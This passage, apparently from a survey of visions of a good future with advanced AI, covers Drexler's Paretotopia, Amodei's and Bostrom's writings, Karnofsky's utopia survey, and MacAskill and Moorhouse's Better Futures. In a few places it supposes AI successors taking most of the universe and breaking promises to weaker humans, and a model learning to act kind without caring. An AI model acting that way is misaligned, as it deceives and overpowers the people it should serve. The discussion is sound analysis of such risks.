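Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, makes a more hopeful argument about powerful rivals. He uses "Paretotopia" to mean a future in which AI makes so much new wealth possible that almost everyone gains by cooperating. The name refers to the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it benefits someone and harms nobody.

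The argument works best if each extra unit of wealth matters less than the one before. Suppose two powers have 1 unit each today. If they cooperate, each will have 1,000. If they fight, the winner will have 2,000 and the loser will still have 1. Let each value its wealth by its logarithm, so that every tenfold increase is worth the same. Cooperation is then worth log₁₀ 1,000 = 3, victory 3.3 and defeat 0. Fighting pays only if the chance of winning, p, satisfies

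3.3p > 3, or p > 0.91

A power that valued every unit of resources equally would fight at anything better than even odds. So abundance makes peace more attractive, but mainly to those whose wants can be satisfied. It does little to calm someone who wants to fill the universe with copies of himself, or who cares about having more than his rival. It also can't duplicate a holy site that two religions claim.

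Easier bargaining would help the parties reach agreement. Today a hundred residents who lose sleep because of a nightclub may find it too much trouble to negotiate with the owner, even if they would pay for soundproofing. If each resident had an AI agent, the agents could find one another, work out a fair contribution and draw up the contract in seconds. Economists call this Coasean bargaining, after Ronald Coase, who studied how the effort and expense of making deals prevent good ones.

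The main problem is that a bargain reflects what each side brings to it. If a resident can't pay and the owner has the right to make noise, she won't get any sleep, however easy it is to negotiate. People whose work nobody wants would be in that position in many bargains. They could gain from abundance if they started with shares, land or enforceable rights. The survey warns that those with a head start may use it to secure a permanent advantage, and that people could make a last scramble for position just before the abundance arrives.

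### A share of the universe

Some people expect AIs to become so powerful that humanity can't keep control of most of the future, and they suggest that humanity might negotiate for a part of it. Under what the survey calls a cosmic bargain, AI successors would take most of the universe and leave humans a region in which to live as they liked. A small region might be plenty, since the Sun alone gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses now.

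Humanity has something to offer today because it can decide whether to build and release these systems. Later, the AIs would need another reason to keep their promise. For example, they might want a reputation for honesty among other AIs and use their treatment of humans as proof of it. This gives some hope if many AIs need one another's trust, but almost none if one AI dominates.

Stronger parties have often broken promises to weaker ones when they found a reason to. In 1868 the United States recognised the Black Hills as Lakota land by treaty. Prospectors found gold there six years later, and in 1877 Congress took the hills. An AI might keep its promises more reliably, but people would need some way to check. According to the survey, anyone who understood an AI well enough to know it would keep the bargain could probably have built an aligned AI instead. Better tools for inspecting AIs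 would therefore make the bargain safer but less useful.

### Care between unequals

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who gave the other keynote in July 2025, thinks future beings will vary enormously in intelligence and power, and that people should look for healthy relationships between unequals. His model is the relationship between a parent and child. A good parent doesn't feed a three-year-old in exchange for work, but doesn't let her decide everything either. This reverses Moravec's comparison, because here humans are the children.

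If AIs cared for people in this way, their care would be a stronger protection than any bargain, because it wouldn't lapse when people had nothing left to offer. The difficulty is creating that care, and someone in the audience asked Ngo how to do it. According to Schaeffer's notes, he replied that an earlier version of his vision had been an aristocracy in which only the wishes of the more capable agents mattered. Combining it with modern ideas of equality was new, he said, and needed a lot of work.

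At the same workshop, Jacob Steinhardt, who heads the AI research organisation Transluce, proposed filling the internet with examples of AIs acting on decent values, so that future models would learn from them as children learn from moral fables. This is easy enough to try, but a model might learn to behave kindly without caring about anyone, as Byrnes worried in his exchange with Millidge.

Even if an AI really cared about people, that might not be enough to protect them. Children normally grow up and can then judge how their parents treated them, and until then teachers, doctors and courts can step in, but humans would always be weaker than the AI. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume the governing and the governed have roughly similar minds. Citizens can hold a finance minister to account because some of them understand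 finance as well as she does. If no human could follow an AI's reasons, people would have to ask another AI whether the first was looking after them. That could work if the two were independent and the second had no reason to protect the first.

### Getting there

All of these protections are easier to describe than to achieve. Courts must be in place to enforce exit rights, and households must already own their shares, before the old order breaks down. The survey's author thinks that most visions skip this transition and so leave out the part that people could do the most to influence.

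The author suggests speeding up the development of tools that help people forecast, negotiate and check whether others are keeping their promises. These would be useful in almost any of the futures in the survey. Whoever develops them could also use them to outmanoeuvre everybody else, so it matters that ordinary people and small states get them early.

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They propose, among other things, that researchers start measuring it, for example by tracking AI's share of national income and the proportion of major company decisions that AIs make. Familiar measures such as wages could mislead people. In a simplified model that they adapt from work by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse only shortly before it can do all of them. Workers in that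 model would have the most power to demand protection while their pay was still rising.

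## Machines of Loving Grace and Deep Utopia: abundance and purpose

Workers may yet win those protections, so that everyone keeps a home, an income and a vote after AI takes over their jobs, but they would still need a sense of purpose. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written mostly about what AI could give people, while Nick Bostrom has written mostly about what people would do once they had it.

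### Fifty to a hundred years of biology in ten

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes what might happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives, if everything goes right. By powerful AI, the term he prefers to AGI, he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and can run as millions of copies that think ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer.

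He asks how much extra intelligence helps with a given task. An air force that is short of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and a laboratory full of geniuses still has to wait for its cells to grow. Suppose a new drug takes twelve years to develop, with eight years spent on thinking, planning and paperwork and four on waiting for cells, animals and patients. An AI that did the thinking, planning and paperwork a hundred times faster would cut the total to just over four years, making research only about three times as fast.

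Amodei expects biology to speed up about tenfold, which would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He thinks roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in the field. These discoveries are usually new ways to measure or alter living things. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that such discoveries depend more on skill than on luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. A large supply of skilled AI researchers could pursue many such ideas at once. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because some experiments can't start until others have finished.

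He expects that in that decade people will prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cure most mental illness, eliminate most cancer and perhaps double the human lifespan to 150. He admits that he had no rigorous method for making the list, and some of it goes beyond the trends he cites. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year, so he infers that people would eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. A hundred years at that pace would cut the death rate by 87 per cent (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). But he also thinks a cut of 95 per cent is possible, which would take nearly 150 years at the same pace. Life expectancy did almost double in the twentieth century, but mostly because fewer children died, and he concedes that slowing ageing is a different problem.

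### Poverty, government and work

Amodei is less confident about poverty, because economies depend on people's choices and on governments that may be corrupt. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within the decade. His "dream scenario" is for poor countries' economies to grow by 20 per cent a year, half of it from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in five to ten years. At that rate, his starting figure of $2,000 per head would grow to only about $5,000 after five years and to $12,400, close to China's level today, after ten. Income per head would grow more slowly than the economy, because the region's population is growing by about 2.5 per cent a year.

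Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, since it would also improve propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wants democracies to form a coalition that secures a lead in AI, keeps advanced chips from its adversaries and shares the benefits with countries that support it. He hopes AI could also help people organise against dictators, if the dictators couldn't block it. A coalition strong enough to make every autocracy give in would be close to a singleton, so it would matter a great deal whether its members stayed democratic.

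Machines of Loving Grace has a short section on work, which Amodei attributes to "a lack of clear answers". He isn't very worried about meaning, because most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't much mind, and he enjoys swimming and video games that earn him nothing. He finds the economic problem harder. People could keep their jobs for a while by doing whatever part of the work AI does badly, but eventually AI would be so cheap and capable that the present economy would stop making sense. He mentions a universal basic income, or an economy of AI systems that hand out resources according to rules derived from human values, but thinks nobody has yet worked out a good replacement.

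### Amodei's essays of 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of AI, Amodei (2026) still believes in the better world he described earlier, but he is much gloomier about work. In 2024 he agreed that comparative advantage would protect workers for some time. For example, a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because she earns more from an hour in court than from an hour of typing. Amodei now warns that this protection fails if AIs are thousands of times more productive than people, because an AI might then lose more by explaining a task to a human than it would gain from the human's work. He predicts that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years.

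He also discusses the worry, set out by Kulveit and colleagues the year before, that democracy depends on the economy needing its citizens. He points out that John D. Rockefeller, the richest American of the Gilded Age, had a fortune worth about 2 per cent of national output, and that Elon Musk has already passed that share. He still thinks people can find purpose in projects they love. But he now imagines that an AI might watch someone all day and tell them exactly what to do and say, and that this could give them a "good" life without freedom or any pride in what they had done.

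Later in the year, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that people who lose their jobs to AI will need both an income and a sense of purpose, and that purpose is "ultimately more important". He doesn't think governments can supply purpose directly, but he thinks they can slow job losses and support people financially while society works out what to strive for. He also wants drug regulators to prepare for many more new treatments, since a drug typically spends seven or eight years in the approval process. If that didn't change, a cure that AI found in the first year of his decade could take most of the decade to reach patients.

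By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was asking the industry to slow down. He still believed, much as he had in 2024, that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he had become much less willing to assume that the rest would go well.

### Cures under any government

Amodei's vision is fuller than most company leaders', but cures and cheap energy would still leave open who governs and who ranks above whom. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, thinks the fundamental question about superintelligence is how much power it gives to whoever controls it, or to itself. People can't easily gain the power to cure without also gaining the power to kill, because useful and harmful techniques are closely related. Nielsen mentions researchers who accidentally made mousepox much deadlier, which raised the fear that somebody could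 do the same to smallpox. If AI fits a century of biology into a decade, such accidents may become correspondingly more frequent.

The best reply is that the cures Amodei predicts would be good on nearly any view. He thinks many different attempts to imagine a good world would end up roughly where his did. Nearly everyone agrees that children shouldn't die of a disease others can prevent, and from there it is easy to accept that everyone's children deserve the same protection. A socialist, a libertarian and a priest could all celebrate the end of malaria. People who live under a bad government also need medicine, so the cures would have value even before anyone settles how society should be governed.

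But this agreement covers only part of his list. Many people would object to screening embryos for complex traits, and a lifespan of 150 would be less welcome in a country whose dictator also lived that long. Amodei worries that people who refuse the new technologies could become an underclass, whereas someone who shares Katja Grace's fear of losing her present life might see refusal as reasonable. Malaria would be gone under either a free government or a tyrant, so its absence is no reason to prefer one to the other. Wanting malaria gone also doesn't settle how much risk to accept to get the cure ten years sooner.

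### One house on the hill

Some goods would stay scarce no matter how rich everyone became. The economist Fred Hirsch called them "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), because their value depends on how much a person has compared with others.

Suppose a village of twenty households has one house on a hill, and each household would pay up to five years' income for it. The richest earns €100,000 a year and the next richest €90,000, so the richest can outbid the rest by paying a little over €450,000. If everyone's income rises tenfold, the same household still gets the house, but pays a little over €4.5 million. The other nineteen can afford better food, doctors and holidays than before, but they still can't get the house on the hill.

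Technology could help if they want the view. Builders could raise another hill, or a headset could show the sea from every kitchen. But if they want to live higher than all their neighbours, only one household can succeed. Likewise, only one person can have the most admired garden or be the first choice of someone whom several people love.

A village can ease this competition by having more things to compete over. With a choir, a chess club and a cycling team, three people can each be the best at something. This works only if villagers care about the clubs, and it does less for those who are not the best at anything. Positional goods would also give people something to strive for in a rich world, though getting them often wouldn't depend on a person's own effort. If the house goes to the wealthiest bidder and AI manages everyone's investments, a villager can't improve her chances of getting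 it by working harder, whereas training would still help her in a cycling race if the rules forbid motors.

### From no jobs to no chores

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is written as a week of university lectures by a fictional version of him, with interruptions from students. He assumes, but doesn't predict, that technology has come close to its limits and that people have avoided disaster and govern themselves well. He then asks whether life would still be worth living if all the practical problems were solved.

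Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy that people often confuse. In a post-work world, machines do all the paid jobs, but people still have reasons to do things for themselves, such as studying to understand the news or tidying the house so they can find their keys. In what he calls a post-instrumental world, those reasons disappear too, because there is always an easier way to get the same result. He also supposes that people could alter their own bodies and minds at will, so the easier way could produce a mood or a skill as well as a tidy house.

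Keeping fit is one of his examples. A roofer who swims to stay strong enough to carry tiles would lose that reason if robots took over roofing, but he would still swim to protect his heart, stay slim and calm his temper. Amodei has this world in mind when he says he would go on swimming and playing games.

Then somebody invents a pill that does everything for the body that exercise does. Tomasz can now have a swimmer's heart without swimming. A second treatment calms him more reliably than the pool, and a third gives him the tired satisfaction of having swum two kilometres. If he was swimming for any of these results, he no longer has to, and he might reasonably wonder why he should get into cold water on a February evening.

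### What Bostrom thinks would be left

Bostrom offers five answers as successive lines of defence. The first is pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly when they discuss utopia, perhaps because they picture a drugged stupor. If Tomasz could feel as happy every day as he did on the best day of his life, that would be an enormous good even if he did nothing else.

The second is the quality of the experience beyond how pleasant it is. A drug could make Tomasz enjoy looking at a blank wall, but he could also take pleasure in something that deserves it, such as a piece of music or a mathematical proof. With an improved mind, he might appreciate far more of both than anyone can now.

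Third, people could do things for the sake of doing them. If Tomasz wants to swim for its own sake, no pill can do it for him. He might have to admit that he never liked swimming much and only wanted a healthy heart, in which case he could stop swimming without losing anything.

Fourth, people could give themselves purposes. Tomasz could decide to swim across the Bay of Gdańsk. An AI could easily carry him across, but that wouldn't achieve his goal, because the goal includes making the effort himself.

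The last defence is that people have ties to one another and to their traditions, and some of these ties call for a particular person's effort. Tomasz's grandfather may have swum the bay every summer and asked him to keep up the custom. Or his daughter may want him to teach her to swim, though an AI would teach her faster. If Tomasz cares about what she wants, he doesn't have to invent a reason to get into the water.

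None of this would protect him from boredom, but Bostrom doesn't think the feeling would be hard to deal with, since people who could edit their minds could remove it. He takes more seriously the possibility that life would become monotonous, whether or not anybody felt bored. Even so, he points out that life already becomes somewhat more monotonous as people age. A baby discovers that there are objects and other people, and that it has hands. Hardly anyone makes discoveries that big at forty, but most forty-year-olds still find life worth living.

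### Are they only games?

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Swimming the bay when a boat is available fits this definition. Someone could say that Tomasz used to keep rain out of people's homes and is now only passing the time.

One answer is that people already put much of their effort into games without thinking it wasted. A mountaineer chooses to climb even though she could often reach the summit by helicopter. But her friends also need her help and her job needs doing, so she can treat climbing as a break from things that matter more. She might feel differently if every day were a climbing holiday. Amodei's examples have the same weakness, because he enjoys his video games in the time left over from running a company.

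Bostrom's fifth defence is the most convincing, and raising a child tests it better than swimming does. A machine could change Tomasz's daughter's nappies and get up for her at three in the morning. It might be more patient than he is and better at noticing that she is ill. If he insists on doing everything himself, she could be worse off, and his sense of purpose would not justify that. But at some point she will want her father at her school play, and only he can meet that need, because a more attentive stranger would not be a substitute.

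An exact copy of the father might deceive his daughter. His reason for going would then depend on whether it matters that her real father is in the audience even if she can't tell the difference, and most parents would say it does. If minds could be edited, she could also remove her wish to have him there, so he would be needed only as long as she wanted to need him. People can harden themselves against one another today too, but not as easily or as completely.

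The charge still has some force, since being needed by one's daughter is different from ending a famine. Someone who has devoted their life to relieving suffering would lose that purpose in Bostrom's utopia. But they could hardly want famine to return. A firefighter who hoped for more fires to put out would have misunderstood his job. If this is a loss, people who did such work for the right reasons would accept it.

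### What Yudkowsky would add

In *The Fun Theory Sequence* (2009), a collection of essays, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the usual pictures of paradise leave out most of what makes a life enjoyable. In his view, people need challenges that stretch them, and these have to keep changing so that there is something new to learn. People also need to use their bodies and senses, which an office worker typing at a screen all day barely does. He also thinks it matters that life gets better over time, since someone who starts with the best of everything has nothing to look forward to.

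He notes that in a world of billions, somebody is always better than you at whatever you do, and you hear about them. He suggests that people might be happier in smaller communities where they could see the difference they made, which is the idea behind the village's choir and chess club.

He is also more worried than Bostrom about sharing the world with much greater minds. Like Pattie, he complains that the Minds of Banks's Culture leave the humans with minor parts. He would rather the first superintelligence were not a person, so that it could work in the background without taking the central role from humans. As in his essay on CEV, he wants people to run their own lives under rules they understand, rather than just receive one improvement after another from something that always knows better.

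This means leaving some things for people to do that an AI could do for them. That is easy to accept when the AI declines to finish someone's crossword, but it would be monstrous if the AI knew how to cure a child and held back so that human doctors could have the satisfaction of finding the cure. Much of the argument about purpose involves the same difficulty. Effort feels more serious when failure would have bad consequences, but then people will sometimes fail, and often somebody else will suffer for it. Yudkowsky's suggestions avoid this best where the stakes are things like friendship, love or reputation, which people can lose without anyone dying.

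### Why the pictures put people off

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, reports that he looked for descriptions of much better societies and liked hardly any of them. He found no social science on the subject, only a field of literary criticism.

One of Karnofsky's examples is *Walden Two*, a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a community whose members work four hours a day and spend the rest on art, sport and study. When he read a summary, each sentence sounded to him like an improvement for most people. But when he pictured the place, he saw "fake-seeming smiles everywhere" and felt a vague pressure not to complain. His impression worsened with further details, such as that the community raises its children collectively and disapproves of personal thanks.

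He thinks utopias tend to sound dull because writers remove conflict, and with it much of what people laugh about, worry about and get through together, so readers find it hard to imagine having the same friendships there. Utopias also sound homogeneous because a writer has to describe a particular way of living. Any one way of living appeals to only a few people, so imagining everybody doing it feels like tyranny. And utopias sound alien because readers value many things about their own lives that they couldn't name and that no author can include.

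The missing ties matter especially. No description of the year 2100 includes the sister a reader calls on Sundays. Yudkowsky's horror story *Failed Utopia #4-2*, from his collection, is about losing such ties. A married man wakes up to find that an AI has moved all the men and women to separate planets and given each a made-to-order partner. His new companion is perfect for him, but he still wants his wife.

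Writers can avoid some of these problems by being vague. Karnofsky gives the example of Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher whose utopia resembles the liberal pluralist futures, with many communities and a right to leave. Readers can fill this in with their own friends and habits, but it gives them little to picture, so few find it exciting. Amodei instead leaves out uploaded minds and space travel because they put people off, and mostly describes familiar lives without disease. That makes his vision easy to like, but it doesn't include the typical day that Sherrinford asked about.

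### Karnofsky's survey

Karnofsky also asked several hundred people, recruited through the online service Positly, to rate descriptions on a five-point scale. He used the most appealing ones he could find in existing writing and several of his own. None averaged as high as 4.

The winner was one of the vague descriptions. In its world, people may do whatever they like as long as they don't interfere with anyone else's life. They can buy or sell anything and choose their children's education, and everyone can afford what they want and has close friends. This result surprised Karnofsky, because the respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left. His description built around government scored very badly. The winning description included wealth and happiness as well as freedom, so we can't tell from its score alone which of these people liked. But a version without happiness and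 wealth still came third, which suggests that freedom accounted for much of its appeal.

An average below 4 could mean that everybody found the descriptions mildly pleasant, or that most readers would love to live in such a world and a minority would hate it. For example, if 70 per cent gave a description 5 and 30 per cent gave it 1, the average would be 3.8. The second case would support Karnofsky's point about homogeneity, since a good future could give the two groups different places to live. Several hundred people from one online service are also too few, and too alike in their politics, to represent humanity.

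### The life or the description

Karnofsky concludes that utopias are hard to describe for reasons unrelated to whether they would be good. Like Yudkowsky, who uses the example of Americans in 1800, he thinks a description of today's world would have horrified most people in the past. Even an ordinary morning in London can be described in a way that sounds like a penal colony: "Members rise to an alarm, travel underground in silence and exchange greetings about the weather."

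If good societies sound nearly as bad as terrible ones, then disliking the description of a society is weak evidence against it. Suppose readers dislike 95 per cent of the descriptions of bad societies and 80 per cent of the descriptions of good ones. A reader who starts at even odds, and then finds that she dislikes the description, should raise her estimate that the society is bad only to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

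A reader who dislikes an imagined future can learn more by asking what she dislikes about it and whether another page of description would fix it. If her sister is missing, the author can add her. If nobody seems to have a sense of humour, that may only reflect the author's lack of one. But in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, the state engineers every child and allows nobody a real choice of partner. More detail about the weather or the food wouldn't make that acceptable, so her objection is to the life itself.

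Reactions to Bostrom's utopia are harder to sort out in this way. A reader who finds it pointless may be reacting to the book's abstract discussion of purpose, which has to leave out the particular people who would need her there. Or she may have noticed that she wants to be useful in a way that no solved world could allow. Imagining her sister in that world would help distinguish these two explanations. If she still found the life pointless with everyone she loves there and wanting her company, her objection would be serious.

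The people who would live in a future aren't always reliable judges of it. Huxley's citizens say they are happy because the state has conditioned them to say so, and people who can edit their minds could make themselves content with anything. A better judge would be someone who had lived both ways and could still leave. Skinner's novel has such a judge, a professor called Burris who visits Walden Two with plenty of doubts and decides to join, but Skinner invented him along with the community, so his choice isn't independent evidence that life there is good.

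## Better Futures: how far a surviving civilisation may fall short

A visitor like Burris can judge only the lives he sees. If Walden Two bought its meat from a farm that tormented its animals, he might settle there happily and never find out. In the *Better Futures* essays of August 2025, MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue that a civilisation could make mistakes like this on an enormous scale, and so miss most of the value it could achieve even if nearly everyone in it were content.

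### Eighty per cent and ten per cent

MacAskill puts humanity's chance of surviving this century, meaning that it avoids a future of near-zero value, above 80 per cent. If it does survive, he expects a future worth less than 10 per cent of the best feasible one. With the round figures, the expected value of the future is

0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

Suppose the chance of survival is 80 per cent and Flourishing, the value of the future if we survive, is 10 per cent of the best possible. The expected value of the future is the product of the two, 0.08. Raising the chance of survival to 90 per cent would increase this to 0.09, while raising Flourishing to 20 per cent would increase it to 0.16. The gain from Flourishing is eight times as large because extra survival only adds chances of a future worth a tenth of the best. Even removing every risk to survival would do no more good than raising Flourishing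 from 10 to 12.5 per cent.

Both starting figures are open to dispute, and MacAskill has changed his estimate of Flourishing. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022) he put it below 1 per cent. He later moved close to 10 per cent because of arguments about trade between people with different values, and he now says 5 to 10. If survival were 65 per cent and Flourishing 50, raising Flourishing to 100 per cent would be worth less than twice as much as raising survival to 100 per cent, compared with 36 times as much using MacAskill's round figures.

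The multiplication also doesn't show which gain is easier to achieve. In a supplement, MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell guess that people neglect Flourishing 10 to 100 times as much as survival. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. By that standard, a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk that everyone in the country dies would be worth more than $1 trillion, while hardly anyone would pay to have distant galaxies put to good use. But they also guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times harder to improve, which roughly cancels out the greater neglect. Since they think the problem of Flourishing is about 100 times as large as that of survival, their guesses would put Flourishing far ahead if taken literally. They claim only that it is at least comparable in priority to survival, so they evidently don't put much trust in the guesses.

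They add that rescuing a world may be worth less than it seems. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and Flourishing at 19 per cent, or badly run, with a 38 per cent risk and Flourishing at 1 per cent. The averages are the familiar 20 and 10 per cent. But someone who actually prevents a catastrophe is probably living in the badly run world, with a probability of

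0.38 / (0.38 + 0.02) = 95%

so the future she has saved has an expected value of only 1.9 per cent. The connection could also run the other way. If very powerful technology is possible, it makes the world more dangerous but also gives a surviving civilisation more to work with.

### A happy world with one grave error

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how easily a surviving civilisation could come close to the best feasible future if nobody made a special effort to find out what was best. They call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible future.

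Better Futures starts with the past. Since farming began, most people have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or punished criminals with great cruelty, and often even the victims didn't see these practices as wrong. Today people keep tens of billions of farmed animals in misery every year, and this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Someone who cares little about animals may still see a catastrophe elsewhere. An opponent of abortion may point to the more than 70 million abortions a year, and an environmentalist to the loss of forests and species. Each objects to something different that most people around them accept.

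Greater wealth would solve some of these problems, so Moorhouse and MacAskill examine their common-sense utopia, where a hundred billion happy people are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. This society could still go wrong in how it treats conscious software. If people own the software, they may give it much worse lives than it could have had. If it gets full voting rights and multiplies quickly, it will soon outvote humans, and someone who believes human values have special importance may think almost everything has been lost.

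The question of what makes a life good raises a similar problem. Today a hospital helps people whether a good life consists of pleasure, of getting what one wants, or of things like knowledge and friendship. An advanced civilisation could design minds to have only one of these. For example, it might fill a galaxy with minds that feel constant bliss but know nothing and love nobody. This would be an excellent outcome if pleasure is all that matters, and a galaxy of scholars and friends would fall far short of it. But if knowledge and friendship matter too, the blissful galaxy would miss nearly all the value it could have had.

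People would also have to decide how many minds should exist and who may settle other stars. Few such questions have an answer that is safe on every reasonable view. Giving each star to whoever arrives first could leave a few greedy settlers with most of the universe. Dividing the stars equally would give many of them to people who had no use for them or would use them cruelly. Leaving them all untouched would please some environmentalists but horrify anyone who thinks a planet of happy people is better than bare rock.

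### Multiplying the mistakes

One bad mistake could outweigh many successes if the value of a future works like a product. Suppose it depends on five things, such as happiness, freedom and variety, and a civilisation achieves half of what is possible in each. It then has

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

of the maximum. Doing well on average doesn't help much if one factor is very low. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which have an average of 0.78 but a product of 0.021. A person's life can be like this. Someone with a loving family, interesting work and plenty of money may still have a hard life if she is in constant pain.

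The model shows how a future that looks wonderful could be worth little, but this result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If the model added the five factors instead of multiplying them, getting half of each would give half of the total. The factors may also rise and fall together, because a society wise enough to treat conscious software well may also be wise about other things. The average product is 3 per cent when each factor independently takes a random value between 0 and 1, but about 17 per cent when all five always take the same random value.

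Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people underestimate how far a surviving civilisation could fall short, because each improvement looks as if it will be nearly enough. A man might think a bigger flat would make his life almost perfect, then move into one and start to notice the noise from the road. Unlike him, the people of a flawed utopia might have no complaints.

### Easygoing and fussy views

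A moral view is "fussy" if it counts so few futures as mostly great that a civilisation would have less than about a 1 per cent chance of reaching one unless people were trying hard to do what was best. It is "easygoing" if it counts many different futures as mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill classify views partly by whether they set a limit on how good a world can be.

On an unbounded view, the value of a future has no upper limit. A total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's wellbeing, thinks two equally happy galaxies are twice as good as one. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even a perfect society confined to the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value. How people used the other galaxies would also matter. If some kind of mind can get far more joy from a given amount of energy than any other, a universe full of ordinary happy people would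 be far worse than one full of those minds.

There is little evidence for such minds. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and in one survey more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This suggests that experiences vary greatly in intensity, but we can infer little from it about how much energy they require. Perceived brightness and loudness also grow more slowly than the power of the light or sound, so a lamp ten times as powerful looks much less than ten times as bright.

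Bounded views set a limit on value, but whether this makes them easygoing depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains countless other civilisations, humanity can add only a tiny amount to the total. Over such a small range, doubling what humanity contributes would still nearly double the value of that contribution, so the view is as fussy in practice as an unbounded one.

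The limit could instead apply to the difference humanity makes, and be low enough that one happy solar system gets halfway to it. How a large civilisation scores then depends on how the view treats suffering. If the view scores good and bad things separately and then subtracts, a civilisation spread over 10²² stars scores almost the maximum of one point for its good things. But it loses half a point if it devotes just one star's worth of resources to misery, because that is enough to get halfway to the limit on bad things too. On this view, a future is close to the best possible only if it contains almost no misery.

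The remaining option is to subtract the suffering from the happiness first and apply the limit to what is left. This view is easygoing, because a large civilisation can contain a lot of misery and still achieve a near-best future. But it also implies that a universe with a million galaxies of misery, and just enough happiness elsewhere to balance them, is no better than extinction. Oddly, adding one happy solar system to that universe would then make it a near-best future.

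Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are a small and rather implausible group, but they consider only views that rank every pair of futures and follow the standard rules for comparing gambles. Many people have no such view. Someone who thinks a future is good enough if nobody goes hungry or lives under a tyrant may have no opinion on whether a second galaxy would double its value. She is about as easygoing as anyone could be, and the essay gives her little reason to change her mind, although its examples might persuade her to add a condition about conscious software.

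### Why reflection may not bring agreement

People may still hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers try to build them. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people will work out what is good and then act on it. Some readers of their drafts were so confident of this that they expected even a world dictator to create a mostly-great future.

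Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people in the future will agree about what is good. People agree about health and wealth today partly because these help with almost any goal, so the agreement may end once everyone has enough of both. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more. Similarly, two people who start at the same spot and walk in different directions are still close after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Some people might also redesign their own minds, which could add to the disagreement.

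Some present agreement also comes from pressure. In 1890, soon after heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation and the Church gave up polygamy. Today most Mormons disapprove of the practice. If AGI made people less dependent on their neighbours' goodwill, such pressure might weaken and old disagreements might return.

Moral progress offers some hope, but many of its successes happened because the victims could protest, strike and argue. Chickens can't do this, and people might design conscious software that never complains. Past progress may also look greater than it was, because people who judge history by modern values will find that it has moved towards them.

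Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and find better arguments. But people may choose AIs that share their outlook, as politicians usually do with advisers, and may ignore advice they dislike. Suppose an AI told a man that after a thousand years of reflection he would see no reason to put his wife's interests above a stranger's. He would probably still put hers first, and many people would think better of him for it.

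Great wealth might make people more generous, since they benefit less from each extra thing they buy for themselves. So far the effect looks weak. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly estimate that the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of what their fortunes might earn. People whose ordinary wants are met can also develop new ones, such as owning more galaxies than a rival.

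Better Futures argues that moral agreement would be hard to reach whether or not moral truths exist. If they do, they may be so strange that people who learned them would not want to act on them. If they don't, nothing would lead people to the same views as they reflect. Even two people who came to care only about pleasure could disagree about which of countless possible experiences was the most pleasant, and on a fussy view that disagreement would be enough for each to ruin the other's plans.

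The case is weaker for people who want to do whatever is good but aren't sure what that is. They treat each other's arguments as evidence, so they have a reason to move towards agreement, as doctors do when they pool their results. Some readers also told Moorhouse and MacAskill that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what those people want. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that everyone may have changed enormously by then, and compare this hope to a six-year-old's confidence that she and a classmate will be best friends for ever. The warning is fair, though hopes like this sometimes turn out to be right.

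Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the idea that, if people won't agree, anyone who cares about the future should seize as much power as possible. A person with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would still have only a ten-millionth. They think she could do more good by assuming that many kinds of minds might come to agree, and by helping to create the conditions for agreement. This argument does not apply to someone who is already close to ruling the world.

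### Stratified utopia

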